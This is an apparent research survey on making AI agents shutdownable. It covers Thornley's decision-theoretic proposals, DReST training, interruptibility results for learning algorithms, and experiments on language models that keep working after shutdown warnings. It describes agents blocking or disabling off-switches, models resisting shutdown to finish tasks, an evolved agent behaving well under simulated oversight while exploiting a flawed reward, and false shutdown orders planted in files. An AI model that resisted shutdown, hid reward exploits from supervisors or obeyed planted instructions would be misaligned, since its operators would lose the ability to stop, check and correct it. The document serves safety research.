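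In Thornley's example, an agent can leave its button alone or block it. If it chooses Leave, it gets a utility of 1 at the first timestep. It then shuts down at the second timestep with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it gets another 2 and shuts down at the third. If it blocks the button, it gets 0 at the first timestep because blocking takes up that timestep, but the probability of shutdown at the second timestep falls to 0.1 and the probability of shutdown at the third rises to 0.9.

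| | Leave | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Total if shutdown comes at timestep 2 | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
| Total if shutdown comes at timestep 3 | 3 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |
| Expected total | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total blocks the button. But Leave is better by 1 no matter when shutdown happens, so an agent that follows Timestep Dominance leaves the button alone. Blocking has a higher expected total only because it makes the longer trajectory more likely, which doesn't count in its favour under Timestep Dominance.

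The principle doesn't make the agent impatient. Suppose it can get 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 10 at every later timestep. The first option is better if shutdown comes at once and the second is better if it comes later, so neither dominates. The agent needs a further rule to choose between them, and under that rule it can still choose the second option.

### When tampering costs nothing

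Thornley's argument depends on tampering always using up resources. One objection is that tampering may use none, as in the setting of his First Theorem. If blocking the button in the example left the agent's first unit of utility intact, both options would give a total of 1 with early shutdown and 3 with late shutdown, so neither would dominate the other.

The agent's behaviour would then depend on the further rule. Thornley suggested, as one candidate, maximising expected total utility among the lotteries that no other lottery dominates. Under this rule, an agent with free tampering would block the button, because blocking has an expected total utility of 2.8, compared with 1.2 for leaving the button alone.

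Thornley accepts that there are exceptions but thinks they are rare and manageable. For example, an agent that wants paperclips might build a factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient place, not because it is trying to avoid shutdown. Operators could guard against such accidents by installing several separate ways to shut the agent down.

Another exception arises if the agent treats its survival as evidence of its abilities. It might think if it resisted and was still running, it must be powerful enough to get 10 at the second timestep instead of 2. Resisting would then give a better result if shutdown comes late and a worse one if it comes early. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, this raises its chance of continuing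 to run only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

Operators can also discourage tampering, for instance by training the agent to dislike it slightly. If the agent follows Timestep Dominance, even a slight dislike is enough to prevent tampering, as long as it makes tampering worse for every shutdown time.

### Resources saved for later

In Thornley's example, the agent gets the benefit of leaving the button alone at the first timestep, before it makes any further choice. If it couldn't use what it saves until later, how leaving the button alone compares with interfering with it would depend on what the agent expects to do then.

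Suppose that blocking the button uses up an hour of computing time that the agent could otherwise use at the second timestep. An early shutdown gives the agent 0 whether or not it has blocked the button. A late shutdown gives it 2 if it has blocked the button. If it hasn't, a late shutdown gives it 3 if it spends the extra hour on its work, but only 1 if, like the translator, it spends the hour on changes that spoil the work. It will later prefer to make those changes.

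A naive agent expects to use the hour well, so it calculates that Leave timestep-dominates Block. It leaves the button alone and then spoils the work. A resolute agent makes the same comparison and does use the hour well. A sophisticated agent predicts the changes, so it compares 1 with 2 for the late shutdown. Block then timestep-dominates Leave, and the principle meant to stop the agent from interfering with the button requires the agent to block it. The agent does this only to get rid of an hour that it would misuse, not to run longer. If it could discard the hour without touching the button, neither option would timestep-dominate the other.

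This is an inference from the definition, not a published result. It also applies to the later version of Thornley's argument, which again compares what the agent expects to achieve for each shutdown time.

### From POST to neutrality

The later version no longer uses Timestep Dominance as a separate principle. Instead, it uses a derivation from POST, intended to show that the agent is neutral, meaning that the agent never accepts a loss to shift probability between trajectories of different lengths.

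1. Call two lotteries "same-length" if they give some probability to exactly the same set of shutdown times, however different the probabilities are. From POST and some further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, Thornley derives that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.
2. If an agent has no preference among several lotteries, it prefers not to pay to change the odds between them. Thornley's example is a customer who gets a free ice cream, with the flavour chosen by a wheel. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.
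3. Now divide any lottery into parts, one for each shutdown time. By step 1, the agent has no preference between the parts. By step 2, it prefers not to make one of them worse just to change how likely each part is.

If resisting shutdown always involves such a loss, the agent always has a way of allowing shutdown that it prefers to resisting. Since it never chooses an option when it prefers another, it doesn't resist.

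An agent that satisfies POST and chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Outside training, a competent agent would not give any shutdown time a probability of exactly 0, because no later evidence could then raise it. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore same-length lotteries, and the agent can prefer one to the other.

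Neutrality alone doesn't settle whether the agent spends or invests. With a few more conditions, Thornley derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+. The agent works out its expected utility for each shutdown time and adds up the results, ignoring how likely each time is. Developers can set in training how much utility at one shutdown time counts against utility at another. Suppose the agent can either earn $1 now or wait and earn $3 at the next timestep if it is still running. Earning $1 now scores 1 for an early shutdown and 1 for a late one, a total of 2. Waiting scores 0 and 3, a total of 3, so the agent waits. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing she does affects when she will die. She would still invest, but she would not pay to live longer.

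An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has complete preferences over the same-length lotteries it meets outside training. In this respect, Wentworth is right that it will act as if its preferences had no gaps. But these preferences give it no reason to sacrifice anything for a longer run, because the gaps have already shaped how it ranks lotteries.

Neutrality also limits which plans the agent adopts. A plan that gives something up to block the button is worse at the outset than the same plan without the blocking, so even a resolute agent will not normally adopt it. Suppose the agent plans to translate one letter an hour and leave its button alone. If its operators reach for the button on the second day, keeping to the plan means letting them press it. The behaviour Wentworth fears would come from an agent that had adopted the expected *result* of its plan, such as finishing the archive, as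 a goal. Resolute choice doesn't require this, but people often turn plans into goals, and a trained system might do so too.

### Plans that depend on news

In one exception, a neutral agent does plan to resist shutdown. Thornley adapts this case from Soares and colleagues' example of an agent that uses its button to avoid bad news.

An agent has earned 2 and is about to learn how a coin has landed. After bad news, it will earn nothing more and shut down at timestep 4. After good news, its operators will shut it down at timestep 3 with probability 0.8. If they don't, it will earn another 3 and shut down at timestep 4.

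If the agent doesn't interfere, its expected total is 2 given a shutdown at timestep 3 and 2.5 given a shutdown at timestep 4, because five out of six shutdowns at timestep 4 follow bad news. The agent adds these to get 4.5. Suppose it could instead arrange to resist after good news, reducing the probability of a shutdown at timestep 3 from 0.8 to 0.2. Late shutdowns would then follow good news more often, and their expected total would rise to about 3.33. The agent gives no weight to how likely a late shutdown is, but it does treat a late shutdown as evidence about the coin.

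In Thornley's version, the agent could build a robot to resist on its behalf. He argues that this will rarely cause trouble, because the agent needs some way to bind itself and binding uses resources. If building the robot lowers every total by 1, the agent's score falls to about 3.33, below the 4.5 it gets by not interfering. He argues that without a robot, the agent will not resist once it has heard the news.

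That last step depends on the planning model. Suppose the agent can resist by itself after good news, and doing so lowers its total by 0.3. Before the coin lands, this plan scores 1.7 + 3.2 = 4.9, which is better than 4.5. After good news, resisting scores 1.7 + 4.7 = 6.4 and not resisting scores 2 + 5 = 7. A naive agent adopts the plan, then drops it after good news. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would drop the plan, so it looks for a robot that doesn't lower its total too much. A resolute agent resists as planned, so it doesn't need a robot.

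Thornley wants agents with preferential gaps to be resolute enough to avoid money pumps, but such an agent might therefore also be resolute enough to carry out a plan to resist shutdown. Petersen's rule would avoid this conflict, because it lets the agent drop the plan once it prefers not to resist. Both the conflict and this solution are inferences from comparing the arguments, not published results.

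### One coin toss or several

Planning also changes the probabilities when an agent chooses at random. Suppose an agent that satisfies POST reaches three points in turn, and at each it can stop or continue without giving anything up. If it tosses a single coin at the start to decide between stopping at the first point and continuing to the end, it continues to the end half the time. If it tosses a fresh coin at each point, it stops at the first point half the time, at the second a quarter of the time and at the third an eighth of the time, so it continues to the end only one time in eight.

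A resolute agent tosses a coin once and keeps to the result. A naive agent may plan to continue to the end, but it chooses again at the next point. A sophisticated agent that tosses at each point also keeps choosing again, but it correctly expects to reach the end only one time in eight. None of these agents has a preference about when to stop, so their behavior differs only because of how often they choose.

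The agent's chance of reaching the end also depends on the number of options in each draw. There are four possible stopping times, counting the end. If the agent draws at random from all the stopping times that remain, it stops with probability 1/4 at the first point, 1/3 at the second and 1/2 at the third. It then reaches the end one time in four, whether it draws once or redraws at every point.

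Repeated coin tosses are dangerous if they decide whether the agent tampers with its shutdown button. Suppose the agent has three opportunities to disable the button, loses nothing by doing so, and has no preference either way. If it tosses once for all three, it leaves the button alone half the time. If it tosses separately for each, it leaves the button alone every time in only one case in eight, and with ten opportunities, in less than one case in a thousand. A small loss from tampering removes this problem, because a neutral agent then reliably refuses.

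### Training agents to choose at random

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tested Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), a way of training agents to satisfy POST. An agent plays the same small game many times and gets less reward if it keeps choosing the same length of game. It can't remember earlier games, so it can't alternate between short and long ones. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible in the time it has.

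The reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *c* is the value of the coin, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a game of that length. *i* is the game's number in the series, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *n* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length. The researchers set λ at 0.9. If there are two lengths and the agent has played two short games, the first factor for the third game is 0.9 for another short game and about 1.11 for a long one. If the agent always chose the same length, the factor would fall below 0.04 by the 64th game.

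The games took place on grids with walls, coins and a button that delayed shutdown. In the main example, the grid holds coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and a game lasts four moves, or eight if the agent steps on the button. The best policy is to press the button half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 in long games and the coin worth 2 in short ones. The researchers trained agents on this grid and eight others with REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Each agent played 2,048 series of 64 games, or 131,072 games.

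They scored the agents on two measures. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a game of the length it chose. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the lengths it chooses, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them nine times in ten, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The researchers prove that any policy that maximizes expected reward over a series also maximizes both scores.

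Thornley and colleagues found that the DReST agents learned to be useful and neutral. The DReST agents did not need many more games to learn to collect coins effectively than agents trained on a more conventional reward.

We can't tell from these experiments whether an agent would choose once or afresh at each button, because each grid has only one delay button. DReST rewards an agent for spreading its games evenly over the possible lengths, however many choices that takes. With three stopping points, it would train an agent that chooses afresh to continue with probability 3/4, then 2/3, then 1/2. But an agent that had learned only to toss a fair coin whenever it saw a delay button would produce a very uneven spread if it later met three in a row.

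In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and to language models, which they fine-tuned with a DReST reward. They report that the training generalised and that the agents were again neutral and useful. According to Thorstad, the agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures in the grid games. This is better evidence than the first experiment that the method could work for larger systems. High scores on these measures show that agents choose evenly between lengths, but the conclusion that they would refuse to give up anything for a longer run also depends on the other steps in Thornley's derivation.

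### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that this kind of training makes agents much less useful in the ordinary sense. In his example, a game lasts two moves, and pressing a button adds three more, which is enough to collect both coins on the grid. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score because the score compares its short games only with other short games.

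The loss has no upper limit. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that always extends the game gets 100, while a neutral agent that picks either game with equal probability averages 50.5. If the neutral agent had to extend the game at three separate points and chose this way at each, it would get the 100 coins only one time in eight.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not paying. This person fails to consider that not paying makes jail more likely.

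Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, as Thorstad notes. Thornley and colleagues explain that they chose it because, if they had counted all the coins, an agent could get the top score only by always choosing the longer game, which is the preference they want to avoid. The small difference they found in training time doesn't answer Thorstad either, since his point is about the coins a fully trained agent gives up.

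Thornley's derivation resolves part of the objection. Outside training, the agent would be choosing between same-length lotteries, so it would not choose at random between a good project and an early shutdown. But it would still ignore how its actions affect the chance of shutdown, and one of Thornley's examples shows how much that can matter.

An agent can earn $1 for its user by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next timestep, it earns another $100 either way. Working leads to an early shutdown with probability 0.01 and stealing with probability 0.99. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing. But for any given shutdown time, stealing earns $1 more, so the neutral agent steals.

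Thornley replies that operators can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing, because it won't resist. He also argues that some recklessness of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose the operators are about to shut the agent down. It can keep working and earn $2, or spend part of its time disabling the button and earn $1. If the probabilities and later earnings are the same as in the stealing case, disabling the button has the same payoffs as honest work did. An agent whose choices depend only on what it earns at each timestep must then choose the same way in both cases, so if it works honestly in the first, it disables its button in the second.

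An agent could treat the cases differently if it cared about more than its earnings, for example if it disliked both theft and tampering. But POST was supposed to keep agents shutdownable even when developers fail to give them the right dislikes. Thorstad would first want to find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown in dangerous situations, because he thinks existing arguments don't settle this. If most agents would stop when someone asked them to and explained why, developers would be giving up a lot of useful work to prevent something that rarely happens.

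## Which planning model trained systems follow

Developers usually choose a learning algorithm and a reward rather than a planning model, so they have to find out after training how the agent treats its own future choices. Researchers have proved, for a few simple algorithms, whether an agent learns to avoid interruption. The evidence for language models comes from experiments, which mostly test whether a model stops when told to, not whether it predicted what it would do.

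### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that are still learning when operators interrupt them. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time the robot goes outside, it rains, and a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. The robot may then learn to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. A robot that could reach its own off-switch might learn to disable it.

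Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. After each step, Q-learning updates the estimate like this:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) × Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s*′ is the state it has reached, γ is the discount factor, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The "max" term is the highest estimate for any action in the new state, whether or not the agent goes on to take that action. Sarsa replaces this term with the estimate for the action the agent really does take next:

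Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) × Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

The difference matters when operators override the next action. As an illustration, take the numbers from the button that overwrites an agent's goal. The agent first leaves its button alone or disables it, which has a reward of −1. It can then work, for a reward of 10, or stop, for 0. If it has left the button alone, its operators override it half the time and make it stop. Set γ at 1 and α at 0.1, and suppose that both algorithms start with an estimate of 10 for leaving the button alone and 9 for disabling it. After one override, the estimate for leaving it alone becomes

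- with Q-learning, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10
- with Sarsa, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

When the agent is overridden, Q-learning updates its estimate using the 10 that the agent could have earned by working, while Sarsa uses the 0 that it got. A second override in a row lowers the Sarsa estimate for leaving the button alone to 8.1, and the agent starts to disable the button. If the agent kept trying both actions, the Sarsa estimate would settle at around 5, and the Q-learning estimate would stay at 10.

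Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as well as if its operators would never interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa lacks it. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Operators who always overrode it in some state would prevent this, so the probability that an override takes effect has to rise towards 1 gradually. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which they call Safe Sarsa, where the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one its operators imposed.

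### How far this resembles naivety and sophistication

Q-learning's long-run estimates for the two options are 10 and 9, the same values the naive agent gave them. Sarsa's are 5 and 9, the same as the sophisticated agent's. More exactly, Q-learning resembles the "ignorant" agent of Everitt and colleagues, which shutdown drills don't correct, and Sarsa resembles their "realistic" agent.

The analogy is loose, however. A sophisticated agent predicts its own choices, whereas an override is something the operators do to the agent. Orseau and Armstrong get around this by counting the override mechanism as part of the agent, so the agent appears to have decided to follow a different policy. The agent's reward also stays the same, so nothing corresponds to the song that changes what Ulysses wants. Sarsa also can't anticipate a danger it hasn't met. Sophisticated Ulysses asks for the ropes on his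 first voyage, but a Sarsa agent would have to stop at the island several times before it learned to avoid it. Neither algorithm can be resolute, because neither adopts a plan.

The analogy does hold for power cuts. If pressing the button moved the agent into an "off" state where no action earned any reward, Q-learning would also assign a value of 5 to leaving the button alone, and the agent would disable it, as the naive agent did.

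### Algorithms that ignore overrides and algorithms that adapt

Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning that it learns the value of the policy the agent is following. Q-learning is "off-policy", because it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction does not determine whether an algorithm resists interruption. The paper analyses any situation in which the action an agent carries out may differ from the one its policy selected, and compares Q-learning with three other algorithms. "Virtual Sarsa", which uses the same update as Safe Sarsa, is on-policy but still ends up behaving like Q-learning. "Empirical Sarsa" learns from the actions the agent actually carries out. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that get the most total reward.

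Langlois and Everitt trained all four in three small environments. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables an off-switch. In another, the agent can drink some whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

The remaining environment models oversight by simulation. The agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and in each it can do the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the real task, the reward is 2 for honest work and 3 for exploiting the flaw. In the simulated task, the rewards are 0 and 1. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

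| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, would exploit both, and is aborted |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | The same |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulated task and exploits it |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Works honestly in the simulation and exploits the real task |

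The algorithms that leave the off-switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore every change to their later actions, including damage they do to themselves. Designers can avoid this if they can make the algorithm treat the whisky as part of the environment and the off-switch as an override.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but ignores any that apply to its present action. It avoids the real task because the supervisor would abort it, but it does not behave well in the simulation to get past the check.

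Evolution strategies do find that solution, and here they come close to resolute choice, though this comparison is an inference and does not appear in the paper. In a tenth of cases, chance sends the agent to the task it didn't choose. When this puts the evolved agent in the simulation, it works honestly and gets a reward of 0, although exploiting the flaw would get it 1. That action is a mistake on its own, but it is part of the policy with the highest total reward. The evolved agent is also the most dangerous of the four, because its good behaviour in the simulation hides the flaw from the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning and virtual Sarsa here, even though these get less reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

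### What this implies for language models

These results come from small environments and older algorithms. Developers increasingly train language-model agents by reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, which score a whole attempt by its result. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safely interruptible. REINFORCE, the algorithm used in the first DReST experiments, is a policy-search method.

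Outcome rewards seem closer to the evolution strategies than to Q-learning, because they too depend on what the agent actually achieves. If the agent in the button example got no credit for interrupted attempts, leaving the button alone would earn 5 on average and disabling it 9, so training would favour disabling it. Developers might discard the interrupted attempts, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if operators step in only when a reckless attempt is about to go wrong, the remaining attempts will make recklessness look successful.

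Training can favour disabling the button only if the model sometimes tries it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports experiments on when language-model agents give up a familiar action that has stopped working. Training with outcome rewards made the models switch more often where it improved the outcome and less often where it didn't. But when switching was rare in the models' initial training data, they failed to discover it during reinforcement learning and switched even less. If tampering with buttons follows the same pattern, a model that almost never tries it may not learn it from interruptions. This is a guess, because the experiments did not involve interruptions.

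Gunter and colleagues treat a deployed language model as a fixed policy that takes text as input and produces more text. They note that whether interventions count as internal or external matters during training but not for the finished policy. A fixed policy can still adjust to experience, since its memory is part of its input. The important question in deployment is how the model responds when it reads that someone wants it to stop.

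### Models that keep working after a shutdown warning

The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and had them request each problem by running a command. Partway through, the models received a message saying that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

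An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent of runs in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the researchers added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Telling it that this instruction took priority over all others reduced this to 2 per cent.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if it ran the command straight after the warning. It complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. With an advance instruction to allow shutdown, it complied in 84 per cent. It complied in every run when the instruction clearly put shutdown ahead of the maths and told it to keep running the command, even when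 it was told it would be wiped and replaced. Under the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish their task under ambiguous instructions. All three models always complied in a control experiment where the shutdown order came only after they had submitted their answers. In 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini had been told in advance to allow shutdown and still didn't comply, it wondered whether the message was part of the real challenge.

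They don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere, and they found that Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well. Critics in the online discussion replied that finishing a task is just the kind of motive that theorists expected to cause shutdown resistance. The disagreement is partly about which risk matters. If a clear instruction stops the resistance, the motive comes from the operators' own words and they can override it, but they may not be able to override a goal that the model acquired in training.

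In the experiment, a myopic agent would have run the command to get its next problem. The models that resisted were reacting to what would follow, so they looked at least one step ahead, as Backward Induction requires. But the experiment can't distinguish naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. A model that wants to finish the maths both before and after the warning has stable preferences, so all three kinds of planner would resist. The advance instruction to allow shutdown also came from the researchers and was not the model's own plan, and nobody asked the models beforehand what they would do.

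### Interrupting recorded work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to test shutdown in the middle of ordinary work. The method cuts off a recording of an agent doing a task, inserts a request to stop, and observes how a model continues. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request comes from the trusted operator. Because the model decides whether to stop, this tests self-executed shutdown.

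The experiment covered seven models and fifty tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). Each model received six kinds of request, such as a direct order or a warning that the computing budget was nearly used up, at ten points of interruption in each task or session, for a total of 63,000 tests.

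Most models stopped most of the time. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent in any collection.

These low rates depend on the signature check. In earlier runs without it, Qwen failed to stop in 47.5 per cent of Terminal-Bench tests and Fable 5 in 23 per cent. A model that stops for anyone is also unsafe. When the researchers hid a false shutdown order in files the models read during their work, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did.

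The researchers also used a separate model to sort the reasons models gave for not stopping. The figures are percentages of the non-compliant responses in each collection.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop but picks "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
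| Reads the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

Some of this non-compliance is confusion rather than resistance, as when a model agrees to stop but picks the wrong option. Biyani and colleagues also caution that a model's stated reasons don't establish what drives it. But doubt about whether the request is genuine can't explain all of the non-compliance, because 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed the signature. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed its shutdown because it hadn't submitted its finished work.

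For the planning models, the most interesting reason is "nearly finished", because it also led the naive agent that had declined a power cut to ignore its shutdown signal. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent at the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent at the end, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. A preference that changes as the work advances would produce this pattern, but so would a constant policy of finishing any job that is close to done, which an agent could have foreseen and endorsed from the beginning. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance instead peaked at 4.5 per cent near the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end, partly because the models became less suspicious of late requests.

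ShutdownMod can't show which explanation is right, because the models never state a plan before the request arrives. In the SWE-chat tests, every model continues the same recorded session, so the earlier work usually isn't its own. Biyani and colleagues also point out that their method misses prevention, so a model that talked its operator out of ever sending a request would look fully compliant.

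### Whether models can predict what they will do

A sophisticated agent must predict its own choices accurately. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses and took the results as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves, but later work is less encouraging.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how twelve model set-ups behaved on nine evaluations and asked each to predict its own rates. One evaluation measured the rate at which a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never do this on any subject.

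The researchers scored predictions by their correlation with behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves scored 0.04. This rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted each model's behaviour about as well, at 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35. Larger models were better at predicting AI assistants in general, but not at identifying how they themselves differed.

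Models asked about themselves gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than they gave for a generic agent, which was the only consistent difference. This resembles naivety, since a naive agent also expects to behave better than it will, but Blandfort and Pawar asked about typical behaviour, not about whether a model would keep to a plan after its preferences changed. A flattering answer also may not be the prediction that guides a model's actions.

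However, a model doesn't need special access to itself to be sophisticated. If it has an accurate theory of how AI agents behave, and behaves like them, it can predict its own choices from that theory. It can also learn from records of its behaviour. Showing models their own measured behaviour raised their score from 0.04 to 0.19, though a different model given the same records scored 0.28. Fine-tuning a model on its own record also improved some predictions, but it changed the model's behaviour too, so the predictions partly described its earlier behaviour. Operators would face a similar problem with the translator that stopped resisting shutdown after reading its predecessors' logs.

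The evaluation closest to shutdown concerns "agentic misalignment", which includes scenarios where a model can resort to blackmail. Here too, models shown the exact scenarios did no better when asked about themselves (0.18) than when asked about agents in general (0.27). A search found no study that asks a model whether it would stop when told to and then compares the answer with what it does.

### A test that would separate the planning models

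Such a study would be a start, but a mismatch between a model's statements and its behavior could have many causes. A test that distinguishes the three kinds of planner needs a preference change that the model could foresee, a plan that the model states before the change, and a chance to depart from that plan afterwards. The following proposed design combines parts of the published experiments.

Suppose a model has the same preferences as the agent that could accept a power cut. At the start of a job, it would most like to obey a stop request without an automatic cut-off. Its second choice is to accept the cut-off, and its last is to ignore the request. Near the end of the job, it will prefer to finish. Researchers ask the model for its plan, offer it the cut-off, and then, near the end of the job, send it a verified request to stop.

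| Planner | Stated plan | Accepts the cut-off? | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | To stop | No | Carries on |
| Sophisticated | To let the cut-off stop it | Yes | The cut-off stops it |
| Resolute | To stop | No | Stops |

Offering the cut-off matters because a model's statements alone are weak evidence of how it plans. Researchers could also ask the model for the probability, *q*, that it will obey. If it values obeying freely at 10, the cut-off at 8 and ignoring a request at 0, it should accept the cut-off when *q* is below 0.8. A model that gives 0.95 and refuses the cut-off is acting on its forecast. That is naive if copies of it obey only 40 per cent of the time. If the model gives 0.4 and still refuses, then like the "ignorant" agent, it isn't using its forecast.

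Researchers would first have to show that the model's preference changes during a job. They could have some copies of the model decide in advance, irrevocably, whether to stop if a shutdown request comes late in the job. Other copies would start near the end of a recorded job, as in ShutdownMod, with no earlier plan. If the copies that decide in advance choose to stop and the late ones carry on, the model's preferences are dynamically inconsistent.

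The late copies also provide a baseline for resoluteness. Suppose 60 in 100 of them carry on. If about 60 in 100 copies that had planned to stop also carry on, the plan has no effect. If only 5 do, the copies seem to be keeping to the plan. But a language model's plan is text in its input, and the model might follow it as it would any other instruction there. Researchers could check this by presenting the same plan as another agent's. If the plan has the same effect, the model is responding to the text rather than keeping a plan of its own.

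Finding a suitable change of preference is harder. The shift in DeepSeek's behaviour on SWE-bench affects fewer than one run in twenty, which is too few for a model to take into account. Clear instructions wouldn't produce a shift, since the models in the DeepMind experiment complied with them every time, and unclear instructions would bring back the doubt about what the operators want. It would probably be better to fine-tune a model so that its preference for finishing grows as it works, and then show it records of how earlier copies behaved. Biyani and colleagues suggest testing models that researchers have deliberately given misaligned goals. Reading the records might itself change what the model does, so the researchers would have to measure its late behaviour again afterwards.
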